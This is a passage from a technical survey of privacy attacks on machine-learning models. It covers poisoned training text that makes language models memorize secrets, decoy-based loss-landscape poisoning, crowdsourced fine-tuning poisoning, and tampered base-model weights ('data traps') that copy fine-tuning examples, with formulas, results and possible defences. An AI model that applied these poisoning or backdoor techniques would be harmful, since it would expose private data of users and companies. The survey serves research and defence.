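If the attacker poisons pretraining, the model could see the secret long after the poison. After 10,000 steps of training on clean text, the attack still worked almost 10% of the time on a fully pretrained model, and 30% of the time on one that was a third of the way through pretraining. However, Panda and colleagues inserted the 50 poisoned texts in consecutive batches. Someone who posts text on the web can't arrange that, and a model might learn less from texts scattered through a huge corpus.

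The other delay is between the model training on the secret and the attacker's first query. In most tests, the attacker could query the model after every training step, so there was almost no delay. When Panda and colleagues made the attacker wait, the model retained the secret for several hundred steps but had lost it after 1,000. Taking a majority vote over many altered prompts helped at 400 steps but not at 1,000. In a test with ten secrets and an attacker who knew their contexts almost exactly, the chance of recovering at least one was still above 20% after 4,000 steps and fell to zero by 10,000.

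With their batch size of 64, 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples, more than many private datasets contain, so a small fine-tuning run could end before the model forgets.

Ordinary data cleaning would probably miss the poison. Panda and colleagues varied ten details in each text so that all 100 were different, and the attack still worked. The repeated sequences of digits are too short for existing deduplication tools to match. A filter could delete all long numbers, but the attacker can put spaces between the digits, and deleting every number would make the model worse at mathematics. Panda and colleagues suggested planting dummy secrets for the attacker to find instead, but did not test this.

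### Surrounding the true record with decoys

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) return to the case of an attacker who knows the whole record except the secret. The attacker might know that a company's files include a line giving Alice's Social Security number, and how the line is worded, but not the number.

They picture the loss as a landscape in which each possible number is a location and its loss is the height. Ordinary training lowers the loss at Alice's real number, but it also lowers the loss at the numbers around it, because the model learns that some nine-digit number belongs in that line. The attacker adds decoys, copies of the line with other numbers, and arranges for training to raise the loss on them. The model can then no longer do well by learning the general pattern, so it can fit Alice's record only by memorizing her number as an exception.

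#### Changing the loss function

One version of the attack changes what training tries to minimize:

total loss = Σ loss on ordinary records − α · Σ loss on decoys

The minus sign means that training makes the decoys less probable, and α sets how strongly. The attacker needs to control the training code or one participant in federated learning.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested the attack on nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. They targeted 100 made-up secrets at once, with 100 decoys for each, and trained for 20 passes over the data. In every model, the attack raised the number of secrets that the model gave a probability above one-half from at most 1 to 99 or 100. If a model gives a secret a probability of one-half, an attacker who samples twice has a 75% chance of seeing it.

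In federated learning, one malicious participant out of ten was enough to give 83% to 100% of the other participants' secrets a probability above one-half. Two standard defences failed to block the malicious updates. A filter called AlignIns, which checks whether each participant's update points in an unusual direction, detected the attacker without rejecting any honest participants.

These rates are very high, but an attacker who controls the training code could instead use Li and colleagues' method, which doesn't require knowing any of the surrounding text. The data-only version is therefore more important.

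#### Using data alone

Someone who only contributes training data can't flip the sign of the trainer's loss function, and ordinary training on decoys makes them more probable, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues had a similar problem when varied random endings weakened their attack.

Al Mamun and colleagues get around this by putting a short string of tokens, q, in front of each decoy. They choose q so that when the model learns the decoy with q in front, it becomes less likely to produce the decoy without q. If x is the known text and s′ is a decoy number, they look for the q that solves

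minimize 1 − cos(∇ℓ(s′ | q + x), −∇ℓ(s′ | x))

The first gradient is the one that ordinary training on the poisoned record will produce. The second is the gradient for the plain decoy, with its sign reversed. When the two point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the poisoned record has the same kind of effect as the altered loss function.

The table shows the share of 100 secrets whose probability exceeded each threshold after this attack.

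| Model | Above 0.1 | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 92% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Average of all nine models | 98% | 86% | 75% |

The paper's main reported result is up to 86% leakage on language models. That figure matches the average at the middle threshold, but some models leaked more and others less. The Llama models leaked the most, even though they were trained with LoRA while the smaller models had all their weights trained.

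The attack is weaker with too few or too many decoys. In a test with a single secret, 100 decoys raised the secret's probability from 0.003 to 0.44. With 50, it reached only 0.09, and with 500 or 1,000 the attack weakened because the loss around the secret rose too far. An attacker with 100 targets would need about 10,000 poisoned records, far more than the few dozen texts used in neural phishing.

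#### The surrogate model

To find q, the attacker has to compute gradients, which normally requires the victim's weights. Al Mamun and colleagues use a surrogate model instead. They describe it as a model the attacker can query, but the attacker also needs its weights, because queries alone don't provide gradients. The surrogate must also have the same architecture as the victim's model.

This is plausible if a company fine-tunes a popular open model and the attacker knows which one, since anyone can download the same file. It is much less plausible if the company uses a closed model or keeps its choice secret. The gradients also match exactly only for the weights the attacker used, and the victim's weights change throughout training. The results suggest the match lasts long enough for the attack to work. But Al Mamun and colleagues report no tests with a surrogate from a different model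 family, so nobody knows how quickly the attack weakens when the attacker guesses wrong.

The added strings could be another weakness, because an optimizer chooses them for their effect on gradients and they may look like gibberish to anyone who reads the data. Al Mamun and colleagues also claim that a related method can recover a secret despite DP-SGD, though it succeeded most clearly when DP-SGD added almost no noise.

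### Getting a model to repeat other contributors' questions

Companies often fine-tune chatbots on conversations that users submit or the companies have saved. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who contributes some of this data and wants to recover as many of the other users' questions as possible, rather than a particular secret. The attacker knows the subject of the data, such as mathematics, but not which base model the company uses, and sees only the text that the finished model writes.

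The attacker submits two records. The first is an ordinary question with its answer. In the second, which is the poison, the user asks for a question on a topic, such as trigonometric equations, and the answer is the question from the first record. The poison teaches the model to respond to a topic request with a question from its training data, even for topics and questions that the attacker never submitted.

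Furukawa and Oprea listed 416 topics in mathematics and coding without looking at the private data. They poisoned only five, chosen because questions on them resembled questions on many of the other topics in a public dataset. After fine-tuning, they asked the model for questions on all the relevant topics, averaging 100 samples per topic. To decide which topics to sample more, they used a small model that had never seen the private data, assuming that questions to which it assigned low probability were more likely to come from that data. This worked modestly better than spreading the requests evenly.

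#### How much the models leaked

The clearest result came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 5,040 ordinary records from the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct. Furukawa and Oprea counted a question as extracted if the model reproduced it almost word for word. Before fine-tuning, the model produced 0.04% of the questions. After fine-tuning without poison it produced 2.38%, or about 120 questions, and with 50 poisoned records it produced 8.84%, or about 445. The count of 50 seems to leave out the ordinary records that go with the poison, so the attacker's full contribution would be about twice as large.

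Furukawa and Oprea also tested a weaker attacker who can only chat with the company's existing model. This attacker asks the chatbot to invent a question on a topic, then asks it that question in a new conversation. If the company saves both conversations for training, they have the same form as the poison in the stronger attack, except that the attacker doesn't write the answers. The table shows the share of questions extracted with 100 poisoned records. AceReason is a dataset of mathematics and coding problems.

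| Dataset | Model | No poison | Attacker submits records | Attacker only chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 2.96% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 2.50% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 3.49% |
| | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 2.75% |
| AceReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19% | 1.28% | 1.86% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.90% | 6.07% | 2.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.84% | 2.59% | 2.76% |
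| | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21% | 5.53% | 1.87% |

Chatting alone usually produced a small increase. One likely reason is that the chatbot's invented questions are repetitive or unlike the real ones. In the main tests, the attacker's own questions came from the same dataset as everyone else's, a match that a real contributor could only approximate.

The effect varies widely, and nobody has explained why. Poisoning tripled the leak from Llama-3.1-8B on AceReason but barely changed it on OpenMathInstruct. Qwen2.5-7B leaked less on AceReason with 50 poisoned records than with none. On a third dataset, of general and financial questions, poisoning increased near-verbatim extraction from the Llama and Mistral models and reduced it for both Qwen models. Those questions average only 12 tokens, and the base models could already write similar ones, so some of the matches may not come from memorization.

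The attacker doesn't seem to need more poison for a larger dataset. Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of poisoned records at 100 while increasing the ordinary data from 2,500 records to 10,000. The share of questions extracted from Qwen2.5-7B on OpenMathInstruct stayed between 6.5% and 7.5%, so the number of leaked questions roughly quadrupled. In property inference, by contrast, the attacker needs to supply a fixed share of the data.

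In the main tests, the attack extracted more data than a backdoor in the base model did. Training only on the responses reduced near-verbatim extraction.

#### Filters that miss the poison

Furukawa and Oprea tried to find 100 poisoned records among 5,040 ordinary ones. They used three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged whether each record suited the task. The programs examined the questions, the answers, or both together, and most of these combinations caught none of the poisoned records. The language model caught about 4% of them.

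The best filter, a program called CVDD applied to the answers, had an F1 score of 0.378. It caught 39% of the poisoned records, and 37% of the records it flagged were poisoned. By using it, the company would lose only about 65 good records, but about 60 poisoned ones would remain. On Qwen2.5-14B, 50 poisoned records did as much damage as 100, so the filter might make little difference.

These were general-purpose filters, and the poison consists of ordinary mathematics. A filter designed for this attack might do much better. In the version where the attacker submits records, each poisoned question appears once as a question and once as an answer, and a company could search for such pairs. The attacker might then leave out the ordinary record or reword one of the two, and it isn't known how much that would weaken the attack.

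### Amplification compared with absolute leakage

All four papers emphasize how much poisoning increases leakage. That increase depends heavily on the measure of leakage and on how much the model leaked before poisoning, so it can be a poor guide to how dangerous the attack is.

| Poison | What the attacker must know | What counts as a leak | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen passage, and copies of it followed by zeros | The words just before the secret, and the model's probabilities | Six-digit secret found within 100 guesses | 10% | 42% |
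| Biographies and similar text with made-up digits | At most, the kind of text before the secret | All 12 digits generated correctly | 0% | 10–80% |
| Decoys with added strings | The record apart from the secret, and the model's architecture | Secret has a probability above one-half | 0–1% | 54–100% |
| Topic requests answered with questions (Qwen2.5-14B, OpenMathInstruct) | The subject of the data | Question reproduced almost word for word | 2.4% | 8.8% |

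Tramèr and colleagues report a 39-fold fall in median guesses, which comes from the same attack as the fourfold rise in the table's first row. No ratio can be calculated for neural phishing because the starting rate is zero. That zero is uncertain, since a true rate of 1% would often produce no successes in 100 trials.

The highest absolute rates come from attacks on secrets that researchers planted, in a format and place that the attacker knew or guessed correctly. In the tests with decoys, the model also saw each secret 20 times. Topic requests have the lowest rate but require the least knowledge from the attacker, and they recovered hundreds of mathematics problems from a public dataset, none of them planted for the test. A leak of 9% would be much more serious if the data were patients' questions to a doctor, but the attack hasn't been tested on such conversations. The attacker would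 also have to pick the real questions out of tens of thousands of samples, many of them invented.

An attacker can extract more from a model by sampling more from it, as well as by poisoning it. When Furukawa and Oprea sampled 1,000 questions per topic instead of 100 from a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B, the share they extracted rose from 6.5% to 19.3%. This threefold gain is close to the gain from poisoning the same model.

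They also tested whether stolen questions would help a competitor copy the fine-tuned model, by training a copy on the model's answers to the extracted questions. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, the copy scored 31.0 with poisoning and 30.3 without, compared with 32.5 for the fine-tuned model and 24.0 for the base model. Almost all the benefit came from questions that an attacker could extract without poisoning. Fine-tuning alone had already raised the leak from Qwen2.5-14B about sixtyfold, so if a company removed every poisoned record, its model would still leak about 120 of its users' questions.

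## Tampered weights that store fine-tuning examples (from 2024)

Poisoned text makes a model more likely to memorize a secret, but the attacker can't be sure it will and can't choose where the model stores the secret. Someone who publishes a base model has more control because they set the weights from which fine-tuning starts. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) used that control to build data traps, small groups of weights that each copy one fine-tuning example and then stop changing.

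In their scenario, the victim downloads the tampered model, adds a new final layer for a classification task, and fine-tunes every weight on private data. The attacker later gets a copy of the finished model and recovers the stored examples from its weights. Song and colleagues had also hidden training data in weights, but their method required malicious code to run during training. A data trap needs no such code because ordinary gradient descent copies the examples into the weights.

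### How a gradient can reveal an input

The simplest trap is a single unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies each input number by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU:

h = ReLU(w · x + b)

Let g be the effect on the loss of a small increase in h. If an example x activates the unit, the gradients are

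gradient for w = g · x

gradient for b = g

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back the input x. Suppose x is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the bias gradient g is 40. The weight gradient is then (8, 28, 20), and dividing it by 40 returns x. A photograph has thousands of numbers instead of three, but the arithmetic is the same. An example that doesn't activate the unit gives zero for both gradients, so it doesn't change the unit's weights or bias.

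In federated learning, a malicious server receives the participants' gradients and can do this division immediately. Fowl and colleagues published such an attack in 2021. The publisher of a base model sees only the weights at the end of fine-tuning. One update changes w by −ηg·x and b by −ηg, where η is the step size, so dividing the change in w by the change in b still recovers x if only one example has altered the unit. But fine-tuning can take thousands of updates, and every later example that activates the unit mixes its own data with the stored example.

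### Closing the trap after one example

Feng and Tramèr's solution is to make the update that stores an example also switch the unit off for good. If x̂ is the stored example, the unit's value on a later input x, before ReLU, is

(w · x + b) − ηg(x̂ · x + 1)

The unit stays off if this is never positive. That requires x̂ · x + 1 to be positive, which it always is when all inputs lie between 0 and 1, as scaled pixel values do. It also requires g to be positive and large enough for the second term to outweigh the first.

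The table continues the example with starting weights of (1, 2, 1), a bias of −2 and a step size of 0.1. The input (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) gives a value of 0.1, just enough to activate the unit.

| State of the unit | Weights | Bias | Value on inputs between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (1, 2, 1) | −2 | Positive for some inputs |
| After an update with g = 40 | (0.2, −0.8, −1) | −6 | At most −5.8, so it never activates again |
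| After an update with g = −40 | (1.8, 4.8, 3) | 2 | At least 2, so it always activates |

With g = 40, the weights change by (−0.8, −2.8, −2) and the bias by −4. The attacker has kept the original model, so they can subtract its values from the new ones to find these changes, then divide the weight changes by the bias change to recover the input. With g = −40, the trap becomes easier to activate, and later examples corrupt what it stored.

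### Why a misclassified example closes the trap

The attacker connects the trap through a very large weight, a, to the model's final layer. That layer gives each of C classes a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities sᵢ. Let vᵢ be the final-layer weight from the trap to class i, and let yᵢ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Then

g = a · Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)vᵢ

When the trap activates, its signal far outweighs the rest of the model, and almost all the probability goes to the class with the largest v. If that class is wrong, the sum is roughly the largest v minus the correct class's v, which is positive. Training can then reduce the loss by weakening the trap's signal, which closes the trap. If the class is correct, g is zero or negative, and the trap stays open.

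Victims usually set the final layer's weights at random before fine-tuning, so the trap favours a random class. With C classes, the chance that this class is wrong and the trap closes is 1 − 1/C, which is 90% for 10 classes and 99.9% for 1,000. With a yes-or-no classifier, half the traps would fail. (The paper once gives 1 − 1/C as the chance of failure, but its derivation implies 1/C.)

The attacker can avoid most of these failures by publishing a ready-made classifier, such as one for medical images, for the victim to fine-tune. This lets the attacker set the final layer too, and connect each trap to a class that the trap's examples are unlikely to belong to.

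### Setting many traps at once

To store many examples, the attacker builds many traps with different weights, so that different examples activate them. The bias of each trap determines p, the share of the fine-tuning data that can activate it. For a dataset of D examples and batches of B, Feng and Tramèr want

p > 1/D and p ≪ 1/B

If p is too small, the trap may never activate. If it is too large, several examples in one batch often activate the trap together, and the attacker recovers a blend of them.

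They tested this on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 in batches of 64, so p had to be above 0.01% and well below 1.6%. They chose 0.1%, so ten photographs could activate each trap. At that setting, a photograph that activates a trap has about a 6% chance of sharing its batch with another that activates the same trap.

With k well-calibrated traps and C classes, the expected number of captures is k(1 − 1/C), or about 58 for the test network's 64 traps and 10 classes. After 20 passes over the data (roughly 3,100 updates), most of the recovered images looked identical to the originals. Some traps had failed to close and held an unreadable mixture, and others held a blend of two photographs from the same batch. Fewer traps failed to close on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and none did when the attacker also set the final layer.

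An attacker can influence which examples the traps capture. When Feng and Tramèr used real photographs as the traps' weights, the captured images resembled those photographs, often with very similar backgrounds.

Feng and Tramèr set the biases using the fine-tuning data itself, which made calibration easier in these tests than it would be for a real attacker. They argue that an attacker could use a similar public dataset, since a wide range of values for p would work. To imitate an attacker's uncertainty, they let about ten examples activate each trap instead of aiming for exactly one.

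### Fitting traps into a transformer

Most large models are transformers, which split an input into tokens (for an image, small patches) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Feng and Tramèr tampered with two transformers, the image model ViT-B/32 and the text model BERT. Both use 768 numbers per token and process them in 12 successive blocks.

#### Capturing whole inputs

An ordinary trap in a transformer would catch single tokens, so the attacker might end up with one word from each of many sentences. To store a whole sentence, Feng and Tramèr use a family of traps, one for each position in it. They rewire the model's first attention layer, which normally mixes information between tokens selectively, to average all the tokens in an input. This average serves as an identifier for the input, and the model attaches it to every token. Each token also carries a code for its position.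 The trap for position j computes

h = ReLU(match with position j + match with the chosen identifier − threshold)

The threshold is high enough that a token has to meet both conditions. All the traps in a family therefore tend to activate on the same input, and each stores a different token. They also close together because they share one output signal. In these tests, BERT needed 48 traps per family, and the block that contains them has 3,072 units, enough for 64 families.

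#### Keeping the model useful

The tampered model still has to work, or nobody will fine-tune it. Of the 768 numbers for each token, the BERT version keeps 512 for ordinary processing, uses 192 to recognise and store inputs, and uses 64 to carry the traps' signals to the final layer. The image model keeps 448 for ordinary processing. The traps also take up some of the 12 blocks, so the working part is a smaller transformer inside the original one. To save space, the image model stores each patch of 32 by 32 pixels as an 8 by 8 greyscale thumbnail, so the attacker recovers a whole picture at 56 by 56 pixels.

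#### Layer normalization and GELU

Layer normalization rescales each token's numbers to have an average of zero and a standard spread. A strong trap signal would therefore shrink the ordinary features, and it would also weaken the gradient that has to close the trap. Feng and Tramèr solve this by adding a very large constant K to some of the numbers. If the list has m numbers, with m₁ in the part that gets the constant and m₂ in the rest, its spread becomes approximately

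K · √(m₁m₂) / m

This hardly depends on the input, so the layer divides by nearly the same number every time, and the attacker can undo the division with the layer's own scaling weights. In most of BERT's blocks, this change would have damaged the ordinary features, so the researchers instead amplified the trap signals in each block to offset the shrinkage.

Both models also use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that never switches off completely, so a closed trap keeps picking up traces of later examples. GELU's slope is negative for some negative inputs, which can push a trap open. Because GELU behaves almost exactly like ReLU for inputs above about 10 or below about -10, Feng and Tramèr scale up the traps' inputs. They also make the next layer ignore weak signals.

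To close the traps more firmly, they add large constants to the input and give them zero weight in the trap. The constants don't affect which examples activate the trap, but they increase x̂ · x, which increases the term that closes the trap.

### What the transformer attacks recovered

Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable greyscale copies of whole pictures from the image model, which was fine-tuned on pictures of 101 kinds of object. They also built a simpler version that stores separate patches from many pictures. Some of those patches showed little, but others included a dog's face.

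They fine-tuned BERT on TREC, a set of 5,452 short questions sorted into 50 categories. The paper lists 16 reconstructions from one run, and 13 of them contain a complete training question. An error-free one is "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Others end in a few stray words, because a short question doesn't activate every trap in its family and the remaining traps catch words from later questions. Two of the 16 came from traps that many questions had activated, and one is a jumble of about four questions. A cleaner list in the paper comes from the best of several runs.

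When the attacker also set BERT's final layer, the attack worked with only six categories. Most of the 32 reconstructions in that test closely matched a training question, although several were repetitive fragments.

The traps made the image model noticeably less accurate.

| Version of the image model | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% |
| Cut down to make room for traps | 91.3% |
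| With traps added | 82.6% |

A company comparing several base models would probably reject one that was 12 points worse. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could start with a larger, more capable model to make up the difference, but they did not test this. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the traps more reliable, but accuracy fell further, to 67.8%.

### Recovering an image through queries alone

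An attacker without the weights can sometimes reconstruct a trap's contents by querying the model. The trap is connected to a very large weight, so the model's output changes sharply when the trap switches on. The attacker sets every input number to zero except one, and finds the value c at which the switch happens. At that point w₁c + b = 0, so

−1/c = w₁/b

If the update that stored the example was much larger than the original weights and bias, this ratio is close to the first number of the stored example.

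If g had been 4,000 instead of 40 in the earlier illustration, the weights would be (−79, −278, −199) and the bias −402. Varying the first number, the attacker would find the switch at about −5.09, and −1/(−5.09) is 0.197, close to the true value of 0.2. The other two numbers come out as 0.69 and 0.50.

Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 photograph from their small network in this way. It took fewer than 10,000 queries to find all 3,072 of its pixel values. They did not extend the method to transformers. It also depends on a permissive query service, since the attacker must see how the scores change and submit numbers such as −5.09, which is not a valid brightness for a pixel. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would block these queries. (With a different backdoor, the same paper shows that queries can reveal whether a chosen record was in the data, and uses it to test the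 guarantees of DP-SGD.)

### How much of the success is guaranteed

Feng and Tramèr claim in their abstract that attackers can reconstruct fine-tuning examples "with a guaranteed success". This is fair for a single ReLU unit, where the division must return the example if exactly one example activates the unit, the model misclassifies that example, and the update is large enough. Attacks that rely on memorization have no such guarantee, because even a well-poisoned model may fail to learn a secret.

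But the attacker can't guarantee those conditions, especially in a transformer, where a trap that fails to close can produce huge gradients that ruin the whole model. Feng and Tramèr therefore used fewer traps than classes and report results only from runs where the model stayed useful. They assume that a victim whose fine-tuning failed would try again with different settings.

By their formula, if BERT has 16 families of traps and 50 classes, and each family fails independently, the chance that all of them close is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. With ten traps and a two-class task such as spam filtering, it drops to about 0.1%. Nobody can calculate how often the transformer attack succeeds overall without the number of discarded runs.

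The experiments also covered only a narrow kind of fine-tuning, in which the victim trained every weight of a classifier with plain SGD, a simple form of gradient descent. Feng and Tramèr turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and replaced one of BERT's standard functions with ReLU, which an attacker who publishes only weights could not do. They tuned some of the traps' settings over repeated fine-tuning runs, which a real attacker could imitate only by guessing the victim's set-up. Many training programs also cap the size of gradients, which might prevent a trap from closing.

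### Attempts to extend traps to LoRA

LoRA defeats the original design, because a trap in frozen weights can still activate but can't store anything. The small matrices that LoRA trains are no substitute. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that these matrices usually have no ReLU or similar function directly after them, so the attacker can't make each part respond to only one token.

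In their own attack, a malicious server in federated learning sends participants a tampered base model and starting values for the LoRA matrices. The model gives the token at each position very large values, around 100, in places that no other position uses. The server sets matrix A to pick out one of these places for each token it wants, and leaves B at zero. The gradient for each column of B is then a weighted sum of all the tokens, with one token weighted far more than the rest. The server recovers that token by dividing by a known factor and subtracting the position values.

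A LoRA matrix of rank 4 can reveal four tokens this way, so Sami and colleagues used four blocks to recover texts of 16 tokens. The results were almost perfect for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. With 64 texts in a batch, the attack still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens.

In this attack, the server reads the gradients from a single round of training. The tampered model is useless as a classifier because it gives nearly all the probability to one class. Sami and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since the server has the data before anyone notices. But poor performance is a serious problem for an attacker who publishes a base model and waits for the finished adapter. Their experiments don't show that a trap could survive a full LoRA run, or that a victim would keep a model that performed so badly.

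### Language models and the Adam optimizer

Companies usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain SGD. Adam and AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, so each update to a weight depends on earlier examples as well as the current one. NeuroImprint, the attack in *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this mixing by ensuring that each storage unit receives a gradient from only one example. It works on BERT and on the text-generating models GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.2.

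It is also an attack by a malicious federated server. The server adds a small trainable module, an adapter, where text enters the model. The module compresses all the tokens of an example into one list of numbers, so a single unit can store the whole text, and a family of traps is unnecessary. Every unit computes the same weighted sum z of that list but responds to a different narrow range of values:

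output of unit i = z − lᵢ if lᵢ < z < uᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the unit's range. Examples whose values fall in different ranges activate different units.

In the main tests, the victim had 800 examples and the server provided 2,000 units. If the examples fall into the ranges at random, about 67% should have a unit to themselves. The paper's headline range for examples actually recovered is 59% to 79%, although one combination of model and dataset gave 53%.

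With SGD, the recovered texts were nearly exact. Adam adjusts each update for the size of recent gradients, so a single gradient leaves little more than its sign in each weight. The attacker can still look up the closest words, but with some errors. One recovered sentence, about Beyoncé's break from music, began "Beyoncy announced several hiatus beside hers music career". On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, average similarity to the original text was at least 0.95 with SGD, but ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 with AdamW.

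NeuroImprint's units had to avoid other examples for only one pass over the data, whereas Feng and Tramèr's traps stayed closed for many passes. The victim trained for 16 steps with 50 examples in each, covering all 800 examples once. Shi and colleagues also needed a custom function for the narrow ranges, so an attacker would have to supply code or a modified architecture along with the weights. The victim can use LoRA on the other parts of the model without weakening the attack, but the storage layer needs full training.

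The attack changed GPT-2's accuracy as a news classifier by at most 1.1 percentage points. Shi and colleagues attribute this to layer normalization, which subtracts the average of each token's numbers. Their module adds the same amount to every number, so the subtraction should remove its effect. But if the attack works, some of the effect must remain, because the storage units would receive no gradient and could not store anything if the module's output had no effect on the loss. The explanation also doesn't strictly apply to Llama and Qwen2, which use a kind of normalization that doesn't subtract the average.

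Shi and colleagues tested calibration better than the 2024 paper did, by setting the ranges on one dataset and attacking another, with GPT-2 as the model. Recovery was 67% to 74% when they calibrated on questions about medical records and attacked general reading questions. It fell to 25% with SGD and 47% with AdamW when they calibrated on the general questions and attacked consumer health questions. A rough match between datasets is therefore enough to expose some examples, but a poor match can leave more than half of them unrecovered.

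An attacker can also make a language model leak without traps by training it in advance to repeat its fine-tuning queries on command, as in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025). Li and colleagues consider random keys hard to steal through weights alone, but these keys should be easier to steal with a trap, which copies a token however unpredictable it is. However, a few dozen traps in a large dataset would probably miss the record containing a rare key.

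### Finding traps by inspecting the weights

Traps built by hand leave unusual patterns in a model's weights. Feng and Tramèr's transformers contain large blocks of zeros, unusually strong connections and attention layers that compute plain averages. NeuroImprint has many identical rows of weights and an orderly series of biases. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could look for these patterns, and expect an attacker who disguised them to recover less data.

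*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) tested a related check on federated learning attacks that need the first layers of an image network to pass pictures through unchanged. The check measures how strongly a filter transmits one input value compared with everything else. All the natural networks scored below 0.3, while the handcrafted filters scored infinity. Feng and Tramèr's image model also uses filters that copy individual pixels in greyscale, so a similar check might expose it, but the 2023 tests predate their attack.

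Attackers may be able to avoid such patterns by training the tampered weights instead of handcrafting them. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes SEER, an attack that does this. It can recover a picture from a batch of 512 and is hard to detect from statistics on weights or gradients. According to the paper, though, realistic federated systems can easily break the assumptions behind SEER. SEER also reads the gradient from a single batch, so it doesn't have to keep an example intact until fine-tuning ends, which is what data traps were designed to do.

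## Poisoned base models that make membership easier to detect (from 2024)

Data traps can give an attacker whole records, but the attacker usually needs the fine-tuned weights to read them, and a company that offers its model as a service never releases those. In 2024, two groups described attacks, aimed mainly at membership inference, for someone who publishes a base model and can later only query the fine-tuned version. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models*, change the base model's loss on particular records before releasing it. (Feng and Tramèr's paper on data traps has the same main title.) Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PreCurious*, don't need to know any of the victim's records. They control how close the model is to memorizing text of the same general kind as those records. *Rigging the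 Foundation* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) also manipulates pretraining to strengthen membership inference.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tampered with base models to infer overall facts about a dataset. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security is therefore a little generous in crediting Wen and colleagues with first moving privacy attacks from the fine-tuning data to the pretrained weights. But the 2024 attacks targeted individual records, and they no longer required an outsider to slip mislabelled examples into a carefully checked private dataset.

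### Raising or lowering the loss on chosen records

The attacker of Wen and colleagues has a list of target records and wants to know which of them the victim will train on. The targets might be a firm's proprietary documents, for example, and the attacker might want to find out whether a competitor has used them. The attacker downloads an honest model and trains it a little further to minimize

α · (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) · (average loss on the targets)

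The first part keeps the model useful. The second part makes the model unusually bad at the targets because of the minus sign, and α sets the balance between the two. The attacker then publishes the weights without changing the architecture, and has no further influence on what the victim does.

This worked well on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that many people fine-tune into image classifiers. It had little effect on language models, so for those Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the released model has already memorized the targets.

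It seems odd that opposite changes should have the same effect. The table illustrates why they can, with invented losses for one target record.

| Base model | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss afterwards, if the record was in the data | Loss afterwards, if it wasn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss raised | 8.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Loss lowered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

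When the attacker raises the base model's loss on target records, the gap between members and non-members appears because training on the members lowers their loss again. A non-member's loss falls only as much as training on other records happens to reduce it. As with mislabelled copies of a target, the genuine record has a strong effect on a model that gets it badly wrong, but here the attacker plants the error in the weights before that training begins.

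When the attacker lowers the base model's loss on the targets, the gap between members and non-members comes from fine-tuning, which overwrites the model's memory of non-members. Members stay memorized because the model keeps training on them. Adding correctly labelled copies of a target to the fine-tuning data doesn't have this effect, because the copies refresh the model's memory throughout training, whether or not the victim's own data includes the target.

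If a model already knows a text and doesn't forget it, membership is harder to detect. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares a fine-tuned model with its base. The test's average AUC was 0.908, but it fell to 0.781 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on a set of Wikipedia articles, which had probably been in that model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning changed the probabilities of those articles less, so the test had a smaller difference to detect.

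Nobody has explained why raising the loss fails on language models. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues suggested that language models have trouble reaching losses as high as vision models do. In the published version, they suggest instead that the two kinds of model may memorize differently, and they leave the question open.

### How many more members the attack finds

For the image tests, the attacker chose 1,000 targets and the victim fine-tuned CLIP on a random half of the dataset. The attacker then used LiRA with 16 shadow models. For most of the language tests, the victim fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on Wikipedia text with added canaries containing names, addresses and similar details. The attacker used no shadow models in these tests and measured only the probability that the fine-tuned model assigned to each canary. The medical test used ClinicalBERT,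 a model pretrained on hospital notes, and made-up statements linking a patient to a rare disease.

| Model | Fine-tuning data or canaries | Members found at 1% false positives, honest base model | The same, tampered base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo | Simple made-up personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
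| GPT-Neo | Personal details from the ai4Privacy dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
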